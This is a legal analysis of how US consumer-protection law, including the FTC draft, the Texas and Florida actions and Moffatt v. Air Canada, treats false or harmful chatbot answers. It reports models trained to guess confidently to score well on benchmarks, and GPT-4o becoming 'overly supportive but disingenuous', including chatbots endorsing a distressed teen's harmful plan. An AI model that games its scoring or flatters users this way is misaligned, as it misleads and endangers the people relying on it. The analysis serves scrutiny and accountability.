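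The draft does not bind anyone. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC took comments on the draft until July 31, 2026, and the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Among the commenters, EPIC asked the FTC to rescind the whole document, while Sayyed asked it to keep footnote 46 and widen it to also protect ordinary safety training, routine balancing of several objectives and refusals that follow a disclosed policy.

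### Texas and the one-in-100,000 claim

Texas had already brought a case of the kind that footnote 46 leaves open. In September 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software used generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton alleged under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

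Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It paid no penalty. The settlement requires it to define any measure of its products' accuracy that it advertises and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

The advertised figure was very difficult to prove. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. A clinician who spent five minutes on each would need 25,000 hours, or around twelve working years. Software could do some of the checking, but then the company would have to know how often the software missed an error. Any very low error rate is hard to prove for the same reason. A company would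 usually need a large and expensive study to substantiate a claim of 0.001%, whereas a few thousand test questions are enough for a claim of 3%.

Definitions matter as much as sample size. A summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy could kill the patient, yet it might not count as a hallucination because it may contain no false statement. Someone also has to decide which hallucinations are "severe". The duty to publish the definition and the method is therefore the most useful part of the settlement, because it lets a hospital judge whether the number measures what the hospital needs to know.

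The case also shows a limit of the view. Like the FTC in the Workado case, Texas did not require the company to reduce its software's error rate. The hospitals read the advertising but the patients bore the risk, so honest claims protect patients only if hospitals use them to choose better software.

### Whether an error rate is a design choice

Footnote 46 depends on being able to separate errors the technology causes from outputs a company designs. Research into the causes of hallucination makes this difficult. In the most influential account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training.

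In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting, after small corrections. The model will therefore produce falsehoods wherever truth and falsehood are hard to tell apart.

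Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For such facts, the paper ties the error rate to the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. These errors fit the FTC's description of a technological limitation, since they would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes.

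These errors would not have to reach the user, because a model can say that it doesn't know. The second part of the paper explains why models so often guess instead. After pretraining, developers refine their models and compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On 100 questions where a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, it would earn about 25 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so a developer that trains its model to score well on these benchmarks is training it to guess.

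Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a confidence level of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and the 100 guesses that earned 25 points would now lose 200. The model does better to abstain.

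Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show how much this choice can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A newer, small version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model, which guessed more often, gained two percentage points of correct answers but gave almost three times as many false ones. The models differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining, but most of the difference in errors comes from questions that only one model attempted.

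Blaming the industry's tests suits a developer better than blaming its own decisions, but the scoring arithmetic is the same whoever presents it. That arithmetic creates a problem for the FTC, whose test is whether a company designed a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". A developer comes close to that description if it knows its model guesses and keeps it guessing because guessing improves the benchmark scores it advertises. The other objective would be commercial instead of ideological, but the FTC says that motives do not matter.

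The FTC could reply that such a developer did not set out to make answers worse. Many users prefer a likely answer to none, and a model that declined half of all questions would annoy most of them. The FTC could also say that guessing improves some outputs and worsens others, unlike a secret instruction to distort history. This reply works for moderate guessing on low-stakes questions. It is weaker where a developer has evidence that users would prefer an honest refusal, as most presumably would if they asked about the safe dose of a medicine.

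The operator has choices of its own. The shop in the refund example did not train a model, but it can affect the error rate in at least three ways:

- It can pay for a more capable model. Developers sell models at several prices, and the cheaper ones usually make more mistakes.
- It can use retrieval, which means having software find the current returns policy and place it in the model's input with each question. The model then has the right rule in front of it and no longer has to rely on what it picked up in training. The method fails if the software fetches an old page or the model misreads the right one.
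- It can set a refusal threshold, so that the chatbot passes uncertain questions to an employee.

The shop's choice is clearest in the confidence threshold below which the chatbot refers questions to staff. Suppose the chatbot has high confidence on 8,000 of the month's 10,000 questions about sale returns and gets 40 of them wrong. It has lower confidence on the other 2,000 and gets 260 wrong. If it answers everything, 300 customers receive false information. If it refers the 2,000 uncertain questions to staff, 40 do, but 1,740 customers who would have had a correct answer at once must wait. A manager who has seen these figures and still lets the chatbot answer everything has accepted 260 extra errors for the sake of speed.

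The best defence of the FTC's line is that the manager has still not chosen to tell any particular customer something false. A car maker that picks one brake design over another also accepts some rate of failure, and we don't say that it lied to the drivers whose brakes failed. Choosing an error rate is a choice about quality. It becomes relevant to deception when the company describes the quality, or when it knows enough about the errors that silence would mislead customers.

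The phrase "resource constraints" further weakens the implied promise. A shop could say that the cheaper model was the best it could afford, and the FTC has not explained when a spending limit counts as a genuine constraint. So errors caused by choosing a cheaper model probably count as technical limits under the draft. An operator that advertised an expensive model and sent most questions to a cheap one without saying so would lose this protection, but ordinary deception law already covers that conduct.

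So the error rate is partly a design choice. Pretraining makes some errors very likely, and later decisions by the developer and the operator determine how many reach customers. Because almost any hallucination has both a technical cause and a human decision behind it, a more workable version of footnote 46 would depend on what the company knew about its errors, what it could have changed and what it told people.

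### The objection that no neutral baseline exists

ZwillGen makes a more basic objection to the draft. The firm argues that the FTC wrongly assumes a model would give true and neutral answers if developers didn't interfere. A model fresh from pretraining reproduces the patterns in its training text, including false ones, and becomes accurate only because developers steer it. The firm asked three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one added Albert Einstein and the other two added Henry Ford. The question has no single right answer, so neither list can be called a distortion of it.

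The FTC does not need a neutral model to answer this objection. Under its theory, the FTC compares what a company led people to expect with what the company tried to build, and it can prove both with ordinary evidence such as advertisements, training instructions and internal messages. If a developer instructs its staff to make the model misreport a historical statistic, the FTC can show the instruction and the correct statistic. It needs no neutral model for comparison in such a case because the developer set out to make the answer less accurate.

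The objection is stronger outside questions of fact. For a request like the one about influential Americans, the FTC would have to show that the developer's weighting was "worse" than some other weighting, which it has no way to measure. Sayyed would solve this problem by limiting the theory to verifiable questions, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it identified or avoided data the company had promised not to use.

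ZwillGen's argument is strongest against footnote 46. The firm points out that developers must decide when a model should offer a statistical guess and when it should admit uncertainty, and that a stricter setting gives users fewer answers. If choosing that setting counts as steering, the FTC exempts in the footnote the kind of decision it condemns in the main text. The firm meant this as a reason to abandon the draft, but a consumer advocate could use it to argue for narrowing the exemption, so that a developer that deliberately chose a high error rate could not call it a limit of the technology.

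### The objection that nobody has shown the promise exists

Sayyed also objects to the FTC's evidence. Under the FTC's own 1983 letter, the agency must find that a company made a representation. If an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement, the FTC can rely on its own reading. Sayyed cites a federal appeals decision on Kraft for this. Otherwise, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers take the claim from the words. For this he cites a federal appeals decision on ECM BioFilms, where surveys established the implied claim. In the draft, the FTC instead derives one promise for a whole industry from the slogans of a few companies.

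Many of the slogans promise little. "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" look to Sayyed like puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that no reasonable buyer takes literally. The FTC acknowledges that the systems "purport to only strive for" complete accuracy. ICLE adds that the major providers warn users about mistakes. OpenAI, for example, has stated that accuracy "will never reach 100%". The evidence that developers secretly distort facts is also thin, consisting, according to Sayyed, of a single news report about one employee's remarks.

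The FTC could reply that the promise it describes is modest and that a company can make it without a slogan. Someone who sells a calculator implies that it is designed to add correctly, and no one would demand a survey to establish this. The 1983 letter also allows the FTC to presume consumers' beliefs in some cases of omission, as Sayyed concedes. At least one quoted line is more than a vague boast, because a company can be asked to substantiate the word "accurate". Finally, the draft is not a complaint, and in an actual case the FTC would have to prove what the particular company said and could commission a survey then.

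These replies support a narrow promise that the system will try to answer the question asked. They don't establish what consumers believe about training objectives, and the FTC's main statistic, on how rarely people check answers, measures reliance instead of belief. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its Section 6(b) power to demand information from companies and find out what the companies represent, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens. That would be sensible to do before the FTC finalizes the statement.

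The weakness of the implied promise hardly affects the rest of the claims-only view. A specific error rate, like the one Pieces advertised, is an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material, and the meaning of "less than 1 in 100,000" is clear without a survey. The cases that Sayyed and ICLE approve of are of this kind.

### Companies that claim nothing

If only a company's claims about its model can deceive, a company can avoid most of this law by saying very little. A shop that puts its chatbot on the returns page without advertising it has published no accuracy figure for the FTC or a state to test. On the strictest version of the view, the 300 customers who got the wrong return period have no deception claim, and the shop faces less legal risk than a competitor that measured its chatbot and published a slightly optimistic result. This could discourage companies from publishing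 accuracy figures at all.

Supporters can reply that the shop did make a claim, because putting the chatbot on its returns page implied that the chatbot knows the returns policy. But the chatbot gives the right return period 97% of the time, so it is unclear whether the claim is false. A court would have to decide how often an assistant must be right before a shop can fairly present it as knowing the rules, and neither the FTC's draft nor the Texas settlement contains such a number.

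Financial regulators have been less willing to limit the law to a company's claims about its model. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises lenders, warned that financial institutions are legally required to give people certain information accurately, and that a chatbot's wrong answer may itself violate that requirement. Consumer Finance Monitor describes footnote 46 as a departure from that position. Honestly advertising a chatbot's error rate would not help a bank if the chatbot gave a borrower a false figure that the bank had a legal duty to get right.

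## The view that a chatbot's false answer is the company's own statement

Supporters of a broader reading of the law think a shop makes its own statements when it uses a chatbot to speak to customers, even if it publishes no claims about the chatbot. When the chatbot wrongly writes "You have 30 days to return sale items", they say, the shop has made that statement, just as if a sales assistant had said it at the counter. If so, the false answer is deceptive whatever the shop intended.

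This view keeps customers' rights the same when a business replaces staff with software. If a human assistant had given 300 customers the wrong return period, the shop's liability would not depend on how it had advertised the assistant. Under the claims-only view, the same answer would not count against the shop if a model wrote it, so the shop would gain a legal advantage as well as saving on wages.

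### Salespeople who disobeyed orders

Federal courts considered decades ago whether a company is responsible for its salespeople's false statements. The clearest case is *Standard Distributors, Inc. et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1954), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The company sold encyclopedias door to door, and some of its salesmen told people that they had been specially chosen to receive a free ten-volume set and would only have to pay for a supplement, at $3.95 to $8.05 a year for ten years.

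The company had tried hard to stop this. It vetted and trained its salesmen and made each sign a pledge not to make any of six listed false claims, with dismissal as the penalty. It sent them printed reminders several times a year. It told them to show each customer the written contract, which was accurate, and it cut their bonuses when customers cancelled. The FTC found nothing to suggest that these efforts were not "earnest and honest".

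The court upheld the FTC's order anyway. The salesmen were the company's authorized agents, their lies fell within their apparent authority (what a customer would take them to be allowed to say), and the company gained from the sales. The court held that a company's failed attempts to prevent such lies "will not put the principal beyond the reach" of the Act. The order also covered the company's president, over the dissent of one judge who thought the president had done his best.

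The shop in the refund example can take similar steps to most of these precautions, such as testing a model before using it, instructing it not to misstate the returns policy and publishing an accurate returns page. Under the 1954 decision, none of this would defeat a deception charge, but it could persuade the FTC not to bring one. The court accepted that the agency might leave a small problem to correct itself.

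In that case, the FTC proved only about 31 lies over roughly nine years, in which more than 2,000 salesmen sold over 160,000 sets. That is about one proven lie for every 5,000 sales. The true number of lies was surely higher, because the FTC called its witnesses to show a pattern, not to measure a rate. Chatbot errors may be more scattered than the salesmen's lies, which followed a common script, and this affects whether the errors amount to a practice at all.

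Judge Learned Hand, writing for himself and one colleague, explained that the rule is fair because the company picked the agent for a venture from which it hoped to profit. The company, rather than the customer, should therefore bear the risk that the agent exceeds its instructions. This reasoning fits software well, because the shop benefits from the chatbot and, unlike the customer, chose it and can reconfigure it or switch it off.

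Giving refunds did not protect a company either. In *Parke, Austin & Lipscomb, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), another bookselling case, the sellers had cancelled the contract and returned the money whenever a buyer complained of a salesman's lies, but the court still upheld the order. A shop should honour the 30 days for anyone who complains, but customers who quietly accept the refusal still get nothing.

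Most shops rent a chatbot instead of building one, and later cases deal with sellers who used outsiders. In the Ninth Circuit's *Goodman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1957), Abel Goodman sold a home course in mending damaged cloth through as many as 80 salesmen. His contracts called them independent contractors, and he said he had no control over how they worked. The court held him responsible because the salesmen carried credentials naming him and customers signed their contracts with him, so the public saw the salesmen as his agents.

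In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), the Ninth Circuit also applied the rule where a separate company did the marketing. John Stefanchik sold a course on getting rich by trading mortgages and left the marketing to a firm called Atlas. Customers often saw the two as one operation, and the court upheld a judgment of about $17.8 million. The FTC can no longer obtain that kind of award by the same route. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit (2009) treated businesses that hired outside call centres as sellers under the FTC's telemarketing rule, because they kept control of the product, the scripts and quality checks. A shop that writes a rented chatbot's instructions and puts its own name on the chat window is in much the same position.

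### Where the comparison strains

A chatbot is not a legal agent, because only a person or an organization can be one. This probably helps the customer. If the chatbot is a tool, as FTC chairman Ferguson says of AI agents, then no one else made the false statement, and it is the company's own, as a misprinted price tag would be. A court that holds a company responsible for the words of a human agent who lied against orders should have little trouble holding it responsible for the output of its own website.

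A more serious difference is that the salesmen lied to win sales, and the courts relied on this. When a customer asks about returns after buying the boots, the wrong answer does not win the shop a sale. But an answer can be material without affecting a purchase, and a customer who waits until the third week to return the boots has acted on it. Other customers ask before they buy. The difference might still matter to a judge looking for a way to limit the older cases.

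Hand noted that the law left the limits of apparent authority vague. If a customer spends half an hour coaxing the chatbot into "agreeing" to sell a sofa for a dollar, the shop has deceived nobody, because no clerk would have the authority to make that sale and no reasonable customer would think otherwise.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is Canadian. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where Air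 Canada stated that it did not accept requests after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduced rate within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether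 information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

Rivers then found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, but it did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare. Air Canada also invoked its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

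The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Moffatt's damages were $20 too low because of two addition errors of $10 each. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88.

Moffatt won under the tort of negligent misrepresentation, not under a consumer protection statute. Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless and that relying on the answer had caused a loss. The FTC has to show neither to prove deception under Section 5, so it would have an easier case on the same facts.

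The ruling is weaker as a guide to language models. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have followed a fixed script. If so, every customer who asked that question got the same wrong answer, and the error was like a mistake on a web page. The tribunal also heard almost nothing about the care Air Canada took to keep the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested a model thoroughly and could show one such error in 10,000 answers might have won in British Columbia, but it would still have lost under the American cases about salesmen.

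The lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on businesses' pre-programmed tools. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Both descriptions seem right, because the tribunal answered the easy question of whether a company can disown its chatbot and did not need to consider outputs that vary by chance.

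### A proposal to treat every such answer as deceptive

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, went much further. It urged the FTC, with the Air Canada dispute in mind, to issue guidance declaring that any company whose chatbot lies to a customer has violated Section 5. This would in effect make a false answer automatically deceptive, or deceptive per se, whatever the company's precautions or error rate.

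EFF's main argument is that if a company loses nothing when its chatbot misleads a customer, it has no reason to pay extra for a more truthful one, and nobody has a reason to invest in building one. In the refund example, the shop could avoid 260 wrong answers by sending its 2,000 uncertain questions to staff. Suppose that a staff reply costs $4 and that a wrong answer costs the customer $60 on average. Sending the questions to staff would cost the shop $8,000 and save its customers $15,600. The shop therefore has a financial reason to use its staff only if it has to cover its customers' losses.

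But EFF's proposal would not work as written. EFF wanted the guidance to carry "all the fines and other penalties", and guidance can't add to the few situations in which the FTC Act allows fines. The proposal also doesn't distinguish unfairness from deception and ignores materiality, so it would cover a chatbot that gives the wrong year for a shop's founding. The incentive to avoid errors comes from having to pay for losses, and state law could make a shop pay without any rule that every error is illegal.

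EFF accepts that its rule would push chatbots out of high-stakes work until someone solves the problem of false answers. Opponents of broad liability consider this the main objection, since customers would lose the correct answers along with the wrong ones. In the older cases, the FTC avoided that result by using its discretion not to sue over problems that were trivial or disappearing. Private plaintiffs suing under state statutes don't have to show the same restraint.

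An FTC order to stop misstating the returns policy could also expose the shop to penalties for each later false answer, and no one can guarantee that a model will never produce one. The encyclopedia company objected in 1954 that such penalties were unconstitutionally large, but the court declined to decide until there was a violation to penalize. The shop's practical solution is to have the software display the written policy word for word whenever a customer asks about returns. Once the software recognizes the question, the reply doesn't vary by chance. This works for a dozen common questions with settled answers, but much less well for open-ended advice.

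### Banks and their chatbots

In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took a position close to that of the agency cases. *Chatbots in consumer finance* reported that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots and that about 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. It stated that chatbots must comply with federal consumer finance law "like the processes they replace", and warned that inaccurate answers could lead to wrongly charged fees, a worse choice of product or default. In its endnotes, the CFPB cited but did not adopt the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told senators in May 2023 that users need to verify what models tell them.

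The report never had legal force. According to one of its endnotes, it imposes no obligations and does not interpret any statute. That may be why it was not among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew in May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It was still on the agency's website in July 2026, although the CFPB has marked the press release announcing it as archived.

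In the same notice, the CFPB said it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that state attorneys general and other federal regulators could act. The CFPB is now less likely to take action against a bank whose chatbot gets a legally required figure wrong.

### General-purpose assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants answer questions on all kinds of subjects, and most of their answers have nothing to do with their developers' products. The FTC came closest to testing the law on such answers in July 2023, when it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. Such a demand resembles a subpoena and is not an accusation. The FTC asked what OpenAI had done about its products' potential to generate "false, misleading, or disparaging" statements about real people, according to The Star's *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). The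 law firm Mintz (2023) quotes the demand's stated subject as practices that risk harm to consumers, "including reputational harm".

The FTC was also pursuing the narrower theory. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the agency asked OpenAI for all its advertisements and public statements about accuracy, its warnings about limitations and its research into what consumers understood. The agency does not appear to have filed a public complaint.

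False statements about real people fit deception law badly. Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells a user that a plumber has a fraud conviction. The plumber is harmed, but he isn't deceived, because he knows he has no conviction. The user believes the claim but loses nothing unless she was about to hire him. Deception law protects people from being misled in their own decisions, so a defamation claim by the plumber or an unfairness charge by the FTC would fit better.

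The user's case is stronger if she was choosing a plumber, because the false statement then affected a purchase. The FTC's definition of deception does not require the speaker to be the seller. But OpenAI was not promoting a rival plumber or earning anything from her choice. A guidebook that prints the wrong price for a museum ticket also affects a purchase, and few people would call its publisher a deceptive trader.

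In the Air Canada case, much depends on who supplied the chatbot. If Moffatt had got the same wrong answer from a general assistant, the loss would have been identical, but the cases about salesmen would not apply to Air Canada, because it had not chosen that assistant to speak for it. They would not clearly apply to the developer either, because it was not selling flights. Supporters of the broader view could reply that subscribers pay the developer for answers, so each answer is the product. But a wrong answer would then resemble the faulty kitchen scale, and the question would be what the developer had promised about accuracy.

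The view clearly covers some answers from a general assistant. If an assistant tells a subscriber that she can cancel halfway through the month for a full refund, and she can't, the developer has misdescribed its own service, just as the shop did. The same is true if an assistant says it has sent an email when it hasn't. A developer that takes a commission on products its assistant recommends also looks much more like the encyclopedia company than a guidebook publisher.

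If a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a face cream is safe for someone with eczema, the chatbot's answer describes the shop's goods, so a false answer is the shop's own statement, just as a false answer about refunds would be. The chatbot would still be using the shop's name if she asked whether she could deduct the cream from her taxes, but few reasonable customers would think that a cosmetics retailer had authorized it to give tax advice.

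## The view that harmful answers are a failure of reasonable care

A chatbot's answer can do harm without being false. If a distressed teenager writes that nobody would miss her and a chatbot agrees, the reply is hard to treat as a false claim about anything she is buying. The same is true when a chatbot gives accurate information to someone who plainly means to hurt people. Some lawyers and scholars would therefore apply the unfairness test to such answers, asking whether the way the company ran its system caused serious injury that it could have prevented at a sensible cost.

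This approach avoids most of the disputes about deception. Nobody has to decide whether the shop in the refund example made the false statement about 30 days, whether its chatbot resembles a sales clerk, or what anyone intended. Random variation also matters less, because the shop's conduct was the same towards all 10,000 customers even though they got different answers. That conduct includes which model it chose, whether it tested the model, and whether it read the chat logs. A shop that took sensible precautions would not break the law every time its model erred, as it would under EFF's proposal. Nor would a shop escape liability just because it never advertised its chatbot, as it might if only a company's claims counted.

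The phrase "reasonable care" does not appear in the federal unfairness test. Supporters derive it from the rule that a practice is unfair only if its benefits do not outweigh the injury it causes. On the earlier figures, leaving the shop's 2,000 uncertain questions to the chatbot instead of staff cost customers $7,600 more than it saved the shop, which looks like a lack of care. The benefits would outweigh the injury if waiting for a human reply cost each customer more than $3.80.

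The result depends heavily on how one describes the practice. If the practice is offering a chatbot, the benefits include all 9,700 correct answers, and the shop would probably win. If the practice is leaving out a precaution, the only benefits are the money and time saved. The FTC has used both descriptions. It charged Rite Aid with particular failures of testing and monitoring, but when it set aside the Rytr order, it faulted the original complaint for not accounting for the benefits of the whole tool.

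### Wyndham and LabMD

The FTC developed the approach in data security cases. At first it charged companies that had broken their promises to keep data safe. Starting with its 2005 case against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, it also treated poor security as unfair, whatever the company had promised.

In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the FTC could challenge poor data security as an unfair practice. Hackers had broken into the hotel group's network three times in 2008 and 2009, stolen the details of more than 619,000 guests and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC alleged that Wyndham stored card numbers in readable text, let its hotels use easily guessed passwords and did not use basic firewalls.

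Wyndham replied that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the criminals' role did not excuse Wyndham if it could have foreseen the harm. Wyndham also argued that the FTC could then sue supermarkets that were careless about banana peels. The court answered that a supermarket could hardly expect immunity if 619,000 customers slipped on its peels and fell.

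The company also argued that the FTC had never told it what security it needed. The court thought the statute gave enough notice, since any company could see that it called for a comparison of costs and benefits. That comparison weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against the cost of better security. After the second break-in, Wyndham should have realized that its security might fail the comparison. A shop that finds 300 false answers in its logs and changes nothing is in a similar position.

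The court ruled before any trial, so it decided only that the FTC's allegations, if true, could amount to unfairness. Wyndham settled later that year without paying a penalty.

*LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* (2018) reached the opposite result, and the court's reason matters for writing orders about chatbots. LabMD tested samples for cancer. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people. An FTC administrative judge dismissed the case for lack of proven harm, the commissioners reversed that decision, and LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

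The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's careless data security was unfair. It still threw out the FTC's order, because the order told LabMD to replace its whole security programme with a reasonable one and did not prohibit any specific conduct. The court called this an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". It reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would call an expert on what was reasonable, and a judge would end up managing the company's computer security through repeated disputes.

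An order requiring the shop to "take reasonable steps to prevent false answers" would be too vague to enforce, like the order in *LabMD*, but one requiring it to display the written returns policy whenever a customer asks about returns would be specific enough. *LabMD* therefore does not rule out the theory, but it makes the theory harder to apply to open-ended systems, where nobody can list in advance every precaution that a careful company would take.

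### Extending the approach to AI

In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the law professor Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas use data security as their model for dealing with discriminatory systems, such as software that ranks job applicants unfairly or a product that works less well for some groups. They argue that the FTC can reach more kinds of harm than discrimination law can, and more kinds of business, including vendors that sell software to the people who make the decisions.

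The FTC took no action against Rite Aid's vendors. But a developer usually knows more than a shop about the errors its model tends to make, while the shop knows its own returns policy and what its customers ask. A test of reasonable care can divide blame between them according to what each could have found out and fixed.

Many areas of law make liability depend on a state of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that AI programs have no intentions, so a company might avoid liability under these laws by using software. They propose holding the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, including reasonable care, and argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

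Their main examples come from areas such as defamation and copyright. The argument matters less in consumer protection law, because neither of its tests requires intent. But their reasoning helps explain why a standard of care suits a language model. One can compare a company's precautions with a careful competitor's without asking what the model "meant" by an answer.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

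On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a case in Highlands County against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the complaint's ten counts allege violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, one each for unfairness, unconscionable practices, deception and the collection of children's data. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraud and public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole).

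The main unfairness count lists ten practices, two of which differ only in whether OpenAI's age checks were inadequate or missing altogether. Florida accuses OpenAI of:

- offering a product with content unsuitable for children without adequate age checks, without any age checks, and without parental consent;
- leaving harmful information about eating disorders, self-harm and mass murder readily available, even to young children;
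- building in features that promote compulsive and prolonged use;
- releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing;
- failing to warn people of its dangers;
- offering a product that promotes self-harm while claiming that it is safe, and one that works unreliably while claiming that it is reliable;
- offering a product that falsely presents itself as having human emotions, in order to win users' trust.

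Six of the ten would still make sense if OpenAI had never advertised anything or warned anyone. They concern age checks, parental consent, harmful content, compulsive use and testing. The other four depend at least partly on what OpenAI, or ChatGPT itself, told people.

The deception count lists five items. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, as able to carry out complex tasks and as adequately tested, and that it failed to warn of the dangers. The fifth allegation is that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely present it as having human characteristics. Because the alleged false representation there is the model's own words, the count combines the claims-only view with the view that a chatbot's answers are the company's statements. No item treats an individual wrong answer as a violation.

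Florida's evidence of carelessness mostly concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google by a day, that it cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI systems but gave it 1–2%. Much of this comes from press reports and former employees, and the state will need testimony or internal documents to prove it. OpenAI's own publications are stronger evidence. In 2023 it wrote that GPT-4 could respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes, and in 2025 it admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

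Florida describes harms including suicides, killings and delusions that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Most occurred outside the state, but those in Florida include a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. The state doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT's answers lead to such harm. Several of the studies it cites covered a range of chatbots. One tested how they responded to simulated teenagers in distress and found that they endorsed a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month 90% of the time. That rate is alarming, but it isn't specific to ChatGPT.

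In one of the studies, two people sent an AI system very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. It told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Supporters of this view would ask whether the developer had checked how much its medical advice changed with small changes in wording, and what it did about any variation it found. It would not matter to them whether the bad reply was a "statement" by the developer.

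Florida law may also make unfairness easier to prove. Its courts have defined an unfair practice as one that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers", which resembles the test the FTC applied before 1980. The state relies on that definition and argues that its case also meets the modern three-part test.

Its argument on the modern test is thin. It asserts in a single sentence that the harms outweigh the benefits, although hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. It says that people cannot avoid the harms because OpenAI makes no effort to publicize them. ICLE pointed out that the major providers warn users about mistakes, but a notice about factual mistakes doesn't warn them about emotional dependence. The phrase "injury to consumers" raises another problem, because some of the people who died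 had never used ChatGPT, whereas Wyndham's guests had given that company their card details.

### The Florida case so far

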